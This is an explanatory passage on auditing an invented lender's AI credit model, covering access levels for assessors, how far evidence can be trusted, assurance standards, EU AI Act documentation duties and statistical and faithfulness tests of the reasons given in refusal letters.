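C1 to C3 therefore need no white-box access as long as the lender is honest about which system it has connected.

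In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish between an assessor's access to the model, information about it, and time. They propose three levels of access: AL1 combines black-box access with minimal information, AL2 grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 white-box access with comprehensive information. Their subject is dangerous capabilities, but time limits any assessment. They report that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and note that evaluators with more time can debug and rerun their tests.

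Charnock and colleagues also recommend stable access, which lets the evaluator keep using the same version of a model after the developer has replaced it. An assessor needs this to check the lender's letters. By the time there is a full quarter of refusals to sample from, the lender has retrained the model, and tests on the new version would not show why the old one rejected applicants.

Companies resist deeper access because they fear leaks and because it takes up staff time. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors work on the company's premises, or through an interface that runs their analyses without releasing the model's parameters. They observe that a developer's employees may be a greater risk, since competitors regularly try to recruit them. The UK government adds that companies sometimes share more than an assessor needs, which creates security and privacy risks. A lender's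 most sensitive material is probably its applicants' financial records, which is a good reason to have the assessor work on site.

### Whether the evidence can be trusted

An assessor with full access can still be looking at doctored records. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore grade evidence by who could have altered it undetected. A system's own account of what it did gets 0. Logs that the company controls get 1, because the system cannot change them but the company can. Evidence gets 2 if nobody can change it undetected after it is recorded, and 3 if nobody could have faked it beforehand either.

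They also grade how little an AI auditor has in common with the system it audits, and they give the whole audit the lowest of its three grades. The method is meant for AI agents, and they think a conventional model audit is enough for a classifier that scores applications for a human to decide, but the method is still useful for C1. An outside firm paid by the lender gets 2 for independence. A human assessor who checks the letters herself gets 3 for sharing no components with the system. The lender's own logs get 1, so the audit gets 1, and finding someone else to pay the assessor would not raise it. The lender could raise it to 2 by lodging a cryptographic fingerprint of each log entry with an outside party when it sends the letter, because an entry changed later would no longer match its fingerprint. C2 depends less on the logs because the assessor reruns the model.

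The grade for shared components matters if the assessor uses AI to do the checking. Suppose the lender has a language model proofread its letters and the assessor uses a model of the same family to look for errors. If each misses a fault with probability p, and their misses have correlation ρ, then

chance that both miss it = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each checker misses 20% of faults, two independent checkers both miss 4%. At a correlation of 0.5 they both miss 12%, and at 1 they both miss the full 20%, so the second check adds nothing. The assessor cannot solve this by using more copies. A panel of n checkers with correlation ρ is equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, which never exceeds two at a correlation of 0.5. She cannot work out the correlation in her own case from these formulas, but they do give her a reason to use a different family of model or read a sample herself.

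Authentic records may also be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a register of 3,413 web addresses whose operator had to exclude 82 because its readings might have been partial. For 74 of these, the instrument had stopped exactly at its size limit. A fingerprint of a truncated file is genuine, but it verifies only the part that was saved. Ghanem and Al-Bander want each important record to state whether the observation finished, what population it came from and what its makers left out. A lender's log, for example, might omit refusals that staff entered by hand, and cryptography would not reveal the omission.

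### When a sound finding misleads

Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" when someone draws a wrong conclusion by treating a part as if it were the whole, even if the finding about the part is correct. They describe four ways this happens at frontier AI companies, and a lender could run into each of them.

An assessor who examines only the most visible system can miss others. They might test the main credit model but not a separate one, which nobody mentioned, that the lender uses to turn down overdraft applicants. Another problem is configuration drift, where the model stays the same but something around it changes. If the lender switches the reference score from that of the average applicant to that of the average successful applicant, the letters may start naming different inputs.

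Components that work separately can also fail in combination. Suppose the attribution method correctly picks out "three accounts opened since March", and a template correctly translates this category of input as "your credit history". The applicant reads that her history is bad and wrongly concludes that she missed a payment. Brundage and colleagues also warn of companies that protect their public product well but their internal systems badly. A lender would be doing the same if it kept outsiders away from its logs but let any employee edit them.

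Auditing the company as a whole makes sense for a frontier developer, where one neglected internal system could do great harm. For the lender, it would be cheaper to narrow the claim. An assessor who has tested letters from the main credit model between January and March can support a statement about those letters. The lender then has to stop saying that its decisions in general are "fully transparent".

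### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

The opposite mistake is to treat a finding about the whole organisation as if it applied to every part. The lender might answer a complaint about its letters by pointing to a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to run its work, so the certificate concerns how the lender manages AI. It is not evidence that a particular letter gives the true reasons for a refusal.

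A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, makes the certificates more reliable but does not change what they cover. ISO (2025) describes the standard, published in July 2025, as additional requirements for the bodies that audit and certify these management systems. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that a new certification market needs specific criteria for auditors' competence. The UK government reported in 2025 that UKAS was piloting accreditation for these certification bodies.

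So UKAS might properly accredit a certifier, the certifier might correctly confirm that the lender has a procedure for reviewing its letters once a year, and the lender might follow it. The attribution method could still name the wrong inputs, and the reviewers could miss this because they were checking the letters for tone and spelling. The certificate still has some value for the assessor, because a lender with orderly records of who changed what, and when, is more likely to tell her when it retrains the model, which she needs to know for C4.

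### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants distinguish between reasonable and limited assurance. Under ISAE 3000, a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, a practitioner giving reasonable assurance reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. A practitioner giving limited assurance does less work and accepts a higher risk, but still does enough to raise users' confidence by an amount that is "clearly more than inconsequential". She reports only whether anything has come to her attention that suggests a material misstatement.

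For limited assurance on the letters, the assessor might ask staff how they produce them, look for odd patterns and check a modest sample. For reasonable assurance, she would also have to understand the lender's internal controls, such as who can edit the log, and find out whether staff apply them. If something looks wrong during a limited engagement, she has to investigate until she can say whether it amounts to a material misstatement.

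The level of assurance is different from the 95% confidence in C1. An assessor who checks 59 randomly chosen letters and finds no errors has just met that figure, but the calculation assumes the log is reliable. If an employee altered the log beforehand to make it look better, the sample will look just as good, and only the work on controls has much chance of revealing the change.

The standard lets an assessor give separate conclusions on different aspects of a subject, at different levels of assurance. It also says that if the lender puts so much off limits that the assessor would be unable to reach a conclusion, she must not accept the work as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it.

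### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose a finer scale for frontier AI companies, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level depends less on the company's honesty than the one below. The dates are their forecasts from January 2026, and the forecasts for AAL-2 and above depended on investment.

| Level | Duration and access | Main methods | What stays unverified | Readiness |
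|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box, with some internal documents | Auditors run their own tests and interview key staff | Whether practice matches the documents; any deliberate concealment | Already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box, with extensive documents and samples of logs | They repeat some of the company's tests and check that the tested model is the deployed one | Whatever they did not sample; hidden systems; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
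| AAL-3, high | Years; white-box, with authority to examine anything | They monitor continuously and review major decisions as they happen | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself, or collusion between several parties | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records throughout | Several teams inspect without notice, verify hardware and attack their own safeguards | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography | Possibly late 2027 |

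AAL-1 is also called "limited assurance", the term accountants use, but the two scales measure different things. An accountant's level of assurance reflects the risk of being wrong about a defined piece of information, which may be quite narrow. The AALs also rise with how much of the company the auditors have examined.

The main break in the scale comes between AAL-2 and AAL-3, where auditors stop assuming that nobody is actively deceiving them. At AAL-1 they take most of what the company tells them at face value. At AAL-2 they rely mainly on evidence they have gathered themselves, so they can catch sloppiness and cherry-picked results. AAL-3 should expose most concealment, and it requires someone other than the company to fund the audit. Even so, Brundage and colleagues say that a very sceptical party would not rely on it when the stakes are very high. They designed AAL-4 for such cases,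 including verifying a possible agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the highest levels several million dollars a year.

### A level and an access list for the lender

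The invented lender is not a frontier developer, so nobody should apply these levels to it mechanically. AAL-1 would be too weak because it relies on the company's word, which is in doubt here. AAL-3 would be excessive for one credit model. Even the $1 million for AAL-2 would come to more than $300 for each of the roughly 3,000 letters in a single quarter, though assessing one credit model should cost far less than assessing a frontier company.

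The sensible choice is an engagement that follows AAL-2's approach, in which the assessor gathers her own evidence but does not claim to rule out a determined fraud. She can have more access than AAL-2 provides, because a credit model is easier to inspect on site than a frontier model and less dangerous if it leaks. In the accountants' terms, the lender should ask for reasonable assurance on C1 and C2 for the letters from January to March. Limited assurance is more realistic for C3, because the evidence will come from one study in which volunteers stand in for refused applicants. C4 needs new tests after every retraining, so the first engagement cannot settle it.

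For this the assessor needs:

- the model version that produced the January to March refusals, preserved until she has reported, with permission to run it herself and inspect its parameters on site
- the score for every altered application she submits, with no lender staff watching her queries
- the code and settings that turn a score into a letter, including the reference score and the templates
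- all the quarter's refusal letters and logs, from which she draws the sample, with a statement of which refusals the logs leave out
- a list of every model that can turn an applicant down
- a record of changes to the model, the approval threshold and the letters
- interviews with the people who built the system and those who answer applicants' complaints
- at least a month, so that she can repeat a test that goes wrong.

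If the lender withholds the old model, she cannot test C2 and should decline to give assurance on it. Even if the lender grants everything on the list, it could cheat by hiding a second model or by writing false reasons into the log at the moment of refusal. Testing C2 might expose the false reasons, but nothing here would reliably expose the hidden model. ISAE 3000 requires her to ask the lender for a written statement that it has given her all the relevant information it knows of. A dishonest lender could still sign the statement, but its lie would then be specific and in writing.

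## Checking the documentation against the system

The assessor now has the lender's model, its logs, the quarter's letters and a folder of documents describing them. The lender's staff wrote most of the folder for other readers, such as colleagues reusing a dataset, managers approving a new model, or a regulator. She reads it for statements she can compare with something outside the folder.

### What each document is for

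| Document | Purpose | What an assessor can check | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Describes a dataset: its origin, and how people selected, cleaned and labelled it | Whether the data files match the description | Whether the lender trained this model on those files |
| Model card | Summarises a model's intended uses, test results and limitations | Whether the test results come out the same on a rerun | How the model behaves inside the lender's wider system |
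| System card | Describes a whole product, including the safeguards around the model | Whether the described components and settings are in use | Whether the developer left out a component |
| Decision log | Records each decision as the system makes it, ideally with the inputs, score, model version and reasons | Whether letters match the entries, and whether old applications still get the logged scores | Whether the logged reasons are the true causes |
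| Change record | Lists what changed, when, and who approved it | Whether every change in the code's history has an entry | Whether anyone tested the effect of the change |

Records made as events happen are usually better evidence than descriptions written afterwards. The system logs a refusal when it happens, but whoever writes the model card already knows which test results look good. Change records fall somewhere in between, because they are made at the time but depend on busy people remembering to fill them in.

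The EU AI Act makes much of this paperwork a legal duty for high-risk systems. *Article 11*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires a provider to draw up technical documentation before it puts the system on the market, keep it up to date, and make it clear enough for authorities to judge whether the system complies. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. Like Article 13, the duty applies to credit scoring from December 2027. National Law Review describes the amendment that delayed this date by 16 months.

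*Annex IV*, also on the European Commission's site, lists the minimum contents of the documentation. Several items are directly relevant to a transparency claim: the system's version and its relation to earlier ones, its general logic, datasheets for the training data, the measures that help deployers interpret its output, and the changes made over its lifetime. The provider must also include test logs, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. *Annex IV* does not explicitly require a record of the reasons for individual decisions.

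*An analysis of the technical documentation requirements of the AI Act* (2025), a French paper, identifies several inconsistencies and ambiguities in Article 11 and Annex IV. The loose drafting is easy to see in Annex IV, which lists a basic description of the user interface twice and qualifies several items with "where relevant" or "where applicable".

*Article 12*, in the European Commission's text, requires high-risk systems to be technically capable of logging events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logged events must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. *Article 12* lists specific fields, such as the start and end time of each use, only for remote biometric identification. A credit model could therefore probably comply without logging the three reasons for each refusal, so an assessor who wants to test C1 depends on the lender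 having chosen to log them.

Technical standards may give more detail on logging. VDE, a German engineering association, describes a draft European standard that covers how to implement logging and identify the events worth recording. In June 2026, Smith reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that neither this draft nor its international counterpart was final.

*Article 19* requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's summary. If an assessor arrived in November to examine loan refusals from January to March, a lender that kept logs only for the minimum period could already have deleted every entry she needed.

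### How much developers disclose

The most detailed evidence on AI documentation comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies that build foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), rated 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The indicators cover the data, computing power and labour that go into a model, the model's properties and release, and its use and effects.

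Seven companies submitted reports on themselves, and the Index team compiled reports on the other six from public information. Two team members independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed in 89.4% of cases and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then respond, and their corrections and clarifications raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

The final average score in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Some of the fall may come from changes to the indicators, since 55 of the 100 were new and only nine were unchanged. But some companies also disclosed less than before. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025, and AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data. According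 to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier.

These scores measure disclosure. The scorers compare what a company has disclosed with the wording of the indicator, but they don't run the model to check that the disclosure is correct. A company can earn some points by explaining that it lacks the information and naming the supplier that has it. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) acknowledges that its bar for awarding points is low, and its team could not confirm which model a company was running behind its public interface. IBM's score of 95 therefore means that it gave a usable answer to nearly every question, though some of those answers could be wrong.

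The Index is still useful to an assessor because it shows where documents are likely to lack detail. Companies earned only 15% of the available points on the properties of training data, such as its size and the languages in it.

Most models come from less prominent developers than these. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Most models with substantial downloads had a card, but some cards were much more informative than others. Liang and colleagues also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none, and found that adding them was moderately correlated with a rise in weekly downloads. This gives developers a commercial reason to write a card, but not necessarily to make it accurate.

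*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a smaller and newer survey, suggests that model cards omit some topics much more often than others. Of the 100 Hugging Face cards it examined, more than 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, but only about 20% covered interpretability, the topic that matters most for a claim about explanations. This survey, too, counted only which topics were present, and a card that discusses interpretability may still get it wrong.

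Public documents may also become less important as companies disclose more in private. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) followed 13 organisations and found uneven progress in documenting their models' effects, while voluntary commitments and new laws increasingly favour private disclosure. Two researchers reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports for it, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026).

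### From the checklist to the live system

The assessor first checks that the lender's folder is complete, because this is quick and tells her what to ask for. *Annex IV* is a reasonable checklist even for a lender outside the EU. She adds the items that this claim depends on: the reference score, the letter templates and the logged reasons. Beside each item she notes where the lender covers it or why it does not apply, so that nobody mistakes an oversight for an exemption.

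AI agents can help with this search. Wan and colleagues ran one alongside their own researchers for six companies. On average, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information they had found on eight. It also returned material that only looked relevant, and recognizing such material often took expertise.

She then checks each factual statement against its source. If the invented lender's datasheet lists 240,000 past loans in the training data, she counts the rows in the file. If the model card's list of inputs omits postcode, she looks for postcode in the code that prepares the data. She leaves sentences with no source to check, such as "we are committed to openness", out of the evidence.

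Tracing can expose errors that people have copied in good faith. Bernstein's *EU AI Act Article 12 evidence pack*, a software project's guide to assembling records for an assessment, gives the retention period for high-risk systems' logs as ten years. *Article 19* sets the minimum for those logs at six months. A lender that copied the guide's figure would have an error in its documentation that was backed by a respectable-looking source.

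The assessor next reruns some of the reported evaluations. Suppose the lender reports in its model card that the model scores a borrower who repaid higher than one who defaulted 81% of the time. The assessor runs the preserved model on the same test data and should get 81% again, apart from rounding differences. She can't repeat every test, so she picks the results that the lender relies on most and adds a few at random, because if she tested only the important ones, the lender could guess which figures had to be right.

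Outsiders can rarely do this for foundation models. In the 2025 Index, 12 of the 13 companies published evaluations of their models' capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. The lender's assessor has an easier job because she can ask for the code.

An assessor can reproduce the lender's 81% even if the test was flawed. If some of the test borrowers were also in the training data, the model may have scored well because it memorised them, and rerunning the test will give the same inflated figure. To check for this, the assessor has to compare the two sets of borrowers herself. None of the 13 companies in the Index adequately disclosed this kind of overlap.

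After comparing the documents with the files, she also needs to compare the records with the running system. She submits a few test applications and checks that each log entry shows the correct time, model version, score and reasons. If an entry appears only after an overnight job, she finds out what that job does and whether it can change the reasons.

She also compares the log and the letters in both directions, starting from the log to look for refusals that never led to a letter, and from the letters to look for any that have no log entry. For an independent total, she can use the lender's main database of applications, which its accounts department relies on and the letter-writing team has no reason to alter.

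The assessor saves most of her interviews with the documents' authors until she has a list of discrepancies to ask about. A specific question such as "Why does the change record have nothing for 9 February, when someone edited the template?" works better than "Do you record all changes?" She interviews people separately, including both the person who made the edit and the manager who approved it. It also helps to ask authors what they wanted to put in a document but left out.

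DSSG's *AI Assurance Report*, a report template from the Data Science for Social Good group, has assessors rate each stage of a system's life twice, once for process, using interviews, and once for outputs, using code, data and documents. This is a sensible way to check interview answers, because the two ratings will differ if staff describe a careful review that the files don't record. The template is less sensible in placing "inadequate access" at the bottom of its four overall ratings, one step below failure to meet baseline expectations. A reader could easily mistake it for the worst grade, but it means that the assessor was unable to give a grade.

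### Tying a document to one model version

The lender has four models a year, and a model card that is accurate for one may be wrong for the next. A version number doesn't prove which model a card describes, because anyone can label a different file "v3.2". A cryptographic fingerprint, a short string computed from the file's contents, is much harder to misuse because changing a single parameter in the model changes the string. The lender can print the fingerprint on the model card, and the assessor can recompute it from the preserved model and check that the two match.

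The lender can also sign the card digitally with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed the card and that the text hasn't changed since. If an outside service adds a timestamp, the lender can't backdate the card. Bernstein's guide applies similar methods to logs, packaging them so that an auditor can verify them offline.

But a signed card and a matching fingerprint only connect a document to a file. They don't show that the lender used that file to score applicants. Hardware attestation can help show this. Some processors contain a secret key from the manufacturer. When such a processor loads a program, it computes a fingerprint of it and signs the result. If the lender ran its scoring on one of these processors, each log entry could include signed evidence of which model produced the score. This would address the problem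 in the 2024 Index of not knowing which model sits behind an interface.

Even so, a signature proves only who signed a statement, so the lender's signed description of its attribution method could still be wrong if its data scientists misunderstood the method. Attestation also covers only what the processor measured. If the fingerprint includes the model but not the settings file that holds the reference score, the lender could edit that file and change the reasons in its letters while every attestation stayed valid. The assessor would also learn nothing about refusals that the lender processed on another machine. And she has to trust the processor's manufacturer, because anyone who extracts the processor's key can forge its signatures.

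For one quarter's credit decisions, attestation is probably more trouble than it is worth, because the assessor is resubmitting old applications anyway. If several hundred new scores match the logged ones to several decimal places, the same model almost certainly produced both. Attestation makes more sense where nobody can preserve or rerun the model, or where the assessor suspects the lender of forging the log as well.

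### Testing C1 on a sample of letters

C1 requires the letters to state the logged reasons with an error rate under 5%, at 95% confidence. The letters are in prose, so somebody has to judge whether "your recent borrowing" fairly describes "card balances". If the letters used the same codes as the logs, a program could compare all 3,000 or so from the quarter and the assessor would not need a sample. A language model could read all the letters, but she would then have to check a sample of its judgements.

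She works out the sample size by asking how easily a bad process could look good. If a proportion p of letters is wrong, then

chance of finding no errors in n letters = (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 5%, the chance of 59 correct letters in a row is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. With 58 letters it is 5.1%, so 59 is the smallest error-free sample that meets C1. To rule out an error rate of 1%, she would need 299 correct letters. These figures hardly depend on how many letters the lender sent, and a sample of 59 would also be enough if it had sent 300,000.

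The results depend on random selection. The assessor numbers all the lender's refusals from the quarter and draws 59 using her own random numbers, without telling the lender in advance. She also decides beforehand what counts as an error. A missing log entry counts, but a misspelling does not. If missing entries didn't count, the lender could improve its result by losing records.

In the invented case, 58 letters match the log and one does not. It names low income as the applicant's third reason, where the log has card balances. To find the highest error rate still compatible with this result, she solves

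(1 − p)⁵⁹ + 59p(1 − p)⁵⁸ = 0.05

The left-hand side is the chance of finding at most one error. The answer is about 7.8%, or more than 230 of the quarter's letters. That is above 5%, so C1 fails.

One error in 59 is not enough to show that the true error rate is below 5%, although the lender will object that the observed rate is only 1.7%. A lender whose true rate was exactly 5% would have at most one error in such a sample about one time in five. The assessor has not shown that the true rate is above 5% either, but C1 puts the burden of proof on the lender.

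The lender might then ask her to check another 34 letters, since a sample of 93 with one error would have met C1. But this would give the lender a second chance that the calculation did not allow for. If she passed any lender with either no errors in 59 letters or one error in 93, a lender with a true error rate of 5% would pass about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. She could have used a two-stage plan, but only by fixing it in advance with stricter limits.

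The lender's better complaint about the original plan is that a sample of 59, though quick to check, fails many lenders that deserve to pass. Under each plan below, a lender with a true error rate of 5% has at most a 5% chance of passing, but a careful lender's chance of passing varies widely between plans.

| Letters checked | Errors allowed | Chance that a lender with a true error rate of 1% passes |
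|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% |
| 181 | 4 | 96% |

The lender could have had a much fairer test with about three times as much reading, and the two sides should have discussed this when they agreed the criteria.

The assessor still has to find out what went wrong with the one letter. If a clerk edited it by hand, the assessor needs to know how many letters clerks edit. If a template turns the log's code for card balances into "low income" whenever that code comes third, the fault is systematic, and the lender can search the log for every other applicant affected. The lender should send those people corrected letters, but the letters it sent between January and March still fail C1.

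## Testing whether an explanation reflects what the model did

C1 dealt with whether the lender's letters repeat its log. For C2, the assessor has to run the model to test whether the inputs named in the letters drove the model's score.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness (which NIST calls explanation accuracy) from plausibility (how convincing people find an explanation). In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will rely on reasoning that the model never used. Similarly, few refused loan applicants would question "missed payments" as the reason, because it sounds sensible, even if the model had marked them down for their postcode.

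Jacovi and Goldberg want to keep human judgement out of faithfulness tests, because anyone who could tell by reading an explanation that it matched the model would already understand the model. Measuring whether explanations improve people's decisions doesn't test faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would trust the answers with nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though every highlight was random.

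They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it loses information and will always fail in some cases. C2 allows for this by requiring only 90% of refusals to pass.

### Neutralising the named inputs

The test in C2 resembles one of two measures that DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed for models that classify text. Let m be the probability that the model gives to its chosen output:

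comprehensiveness = m(whole input) − m(input without the named parts)

sufficiency = m(whole input) − m(named parts only)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model loses confidence when the named parts are removed. But low sufficiency is good, because it means the named parts alone almost reproduce the output. Negative comprehensiveness means the model became more confident without the parts that supposedly drove its output.

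The invented applicant who scored 570 has a refusal score of 30 points. The assessor converts this to a scale from 0 to 1, with the approval threshold at 0.5:

converted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−points/20))

Thirty points become 0.82. The conversion keeps refusal scores in the same order, so it can't change which of two is lower. The assessor then runs the preserved model on three altered versions of the application:

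- With missed payments, time in the job and card balances neutralised, the refusal score falls from 0.82 to 0.35. Comprehensiveness is 0.47.
- With only those three inputs kept and everything else neutralised, it is 0.76. Sufficiency is 0.06.
- With three random other inputs neutralised, it is 0.77, a drop of 0.05.

The result is 0.47 to 0.05 in favor of the named inputs, so this refusal passes. The applicant's score rose from 570 to about 612 points. Adding the contributions would have given 627, and the difference shows that the inputs interact.

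The assessor can compare 0.47 with the result for the random inputs. DeYoung and colleagues made the same kind of comparison with words. They ranked the words in a set of film reviews using LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the outputs for altered copies of an input. Removing the highest-ranked words gave an average comprehensiveness of 0.187, against 0.058 for random words. On a fact-checking set, they ranked words by attention, the weights a neural network uses to combine them, and got 0.037, hardly better than the 0.034 for random words.

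Their results also include an example of an explanation that was plausible but not faithful. On articles about clinical trials, ranking words by attention matched the evidence that people had marked far better than ranking them at random (0.506 against 0.014), so a reader would have found the highlights convincing. Yet removing the highest-ranked words barely changed the model's confidence, and neither did removing random words. The model was poor at this task, so the result may not hold for better models.

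C2 can pass a letter that is partly wrong. Missed payments were the main reason for this applicant's refusal, so a letter that named missed payments and two irrelevant inputs would probably have beaten three random inputs too. The assessor can look for irrelevant inputs by neutralising each named input separately. She shouldn't automatically reject an input that has no effect alone, though, because it may matter in combination with another. Suppose the model deducts 40 points if an applicant has a missed payment, a court judgment or both. For an applicant with both, neutralising either one leaves the deduction in place, so each looks irrelevant, but neutralising both removes it.

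A lender might also pass by naming the same three inputs to everyone, if those inputs affect most applicants' outcomes. The assessor can rule this out by comparing each letter with that fixed list as well as with random inputs. C2 doesn't require this comparison, so she would have to report it separately.

### Removing inputs in order

Comprehensiveness depends on how many inputs the assessor removes. The number is clear for letters that always name three inputs, but she has to choose one when she compares attribution methods that rank every input. *RISE* (2018) defines deletion and insertion curves for images, which remove the need to choose. For deletion, a program removes the highest-ranked pixels a few at a time, records the model's output after each step, and measures the area under the resulting curve. A small area is good because it means the output dropped sharply early on. For insertion,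 the program starts with a blank image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a large area is good.

Unlike C2, these curves test the order of the reasons. Suppose that neutralising missed payments, then time in the job, then card balances lowers the applicant's refusal score from 0.82 to 0.52, 0.42 and 0.35. In the opposite order, the score falls from 0.82 to 0.74, 0.64 and 0.35. The four scores average 0.53 in the first order and 0.64 in the reverse, so the first order does better on the deletion test. C2 gives both orders the same result because it uses only the final score. If the lender's letters use the phrase "mainly because of", the assessor needs to test the order as well.

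### Inputs unlike any the model was trained on

A model usually can't run with an input missing, so an assessor who removes one has to replace it with another value. For example, replacing a 19-year-old applicant's time in her job with the average for all applicants might give her six years' service. If the score then changes, the assessor can't tell whether her real time in the job mattered or the model was responding to an unrealistic combination of age and service.

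*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how much accuracy a classifier can lose because altered pictures differ from those it was trained on. The classifier correctly labelled 76.68% of photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection. When the researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels with an average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New classifiers trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the original drop came from the strangeness of the pictures rather than the loss of information.

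The choice of replacement also affects which attribution method scores best. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 15 methods on one image classifier and found that their ranking on deletion changed with the replacement. Their ranking on insertion was steadier, but the methods got 80% of their insertion scores from images very unlike the classifier's normal inputs. No existing replacement in the study both removed the information and kept the images close to those inputs.

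The deletion test can rank explanation methods differently depending on what replaces the deleted input. This has been proved even for a linear model, whose workings are fully visible because it only multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Replacing an input with zero changes the output by the weight times the input's value, so a method that ranks inputs by that product does best. Adding random noise to an input changes the output by the weight times the noise, so a method that ranks inputs by weight alone does best.

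Hooker and colleagues' solution is to retrain the model, a procedure they call ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They rank the pixels in every training and test image, replace the highest-ranked fraction, train a new model from scratch on the altered images, and measure its accuracy. The more accuracy falls, the better the ranking. They repeat the training five times to average out chance differences. Most of the ranking methods they tried did no better than a random ranking.

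One check used 16 inputs, only four of them informative, and a ranking that put the useless inputs first. Removing inputs in that order without retraining the model made accuracy fall quickly, so the worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 useless inputs were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

ROAR can also give misleading scores. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred attribution maps before running it. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the model, yet it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also did so in 78 of 81 comparisons on ROAD, a later variant designed to reduce such distortions. This is probably because blurring the map makes the test remove solid patches, which destroys more of a picture than removing scattered pixels. A table of credit data has no neighbouring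 pixels, so this bias shouldn't affect the lender.

Retraining is wrong for C2 anyway because it changes the model. An applicant's letter is about the model used to refuse her, but ROAR would test whether a retrained model could predict well without data on missed payments. If card balances carry much of the same information, the retrained model might use those instead, and missed payments would seem unimportant.

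The assessor can instead keep the model and vary the neutral values. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, study the refusal notices that American lenders must send. They argue for neutral values that score close to the approval threshold, because a notice explains why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving them. By that argument, values typical of applicants who scored just above 600 would suit the letters better than the average over all applicants. The assessor could also copy values from a real applicant who otherwise resembles the refused one. The resulting applicant is more realistic, but someone with a similar history has probably missed payments too, so the copied values may put back the missed payments the assessor was trying to remove.

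The assessor should set the main neutral value and any alternatives before she runs the test, as with the criteria. If a letter passes with one neutral value and fails with another, she should report that.

### Small changes and scrambled models

Stability tests don't remove anything. The assessor changes an application slightly, for example by adding £10 to the applicant's income, and checks whether the explanation changes much more than the score does. A common measure is the largest value of

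change in the attributions / change in the inputs

over many small changes. Jacovi and Goldberg trace such tests to the assumption that a model which makes similar decisions on similar inputs has reasoned similarly. They consider the assumption more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it. A lender that sent everyone the same three reasons would have perfectly stable letters. Reasons can also change honestly: if the third and fourth inputs contributed −10.1 and −10.0 points, a tiny difference in income might swap them.

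In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps by changing the model. A saliency map is an attribution for an image that highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered. In one test, they replaced the trained parameters with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the input, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they trained a model on images with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise the labels, and compared its maps with those of the original model. A map that stays the same in either test cannot be explaining what the original model learned.

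Plain gradients and GradCAM passed these tests, while Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed. For some other methods, including Integrated Gradients, the values in the maps changed but the maps still looked convincing. One map showed the outline of a bird even after Adebayo and colleagues had scrambled several blocks of the network. They also ran an edge detector, which uses no model, and its output closely resembled some of the maps. Anyone who judged the maps by eye could have mistaken the bird's outline for evidence of the model's reasons.

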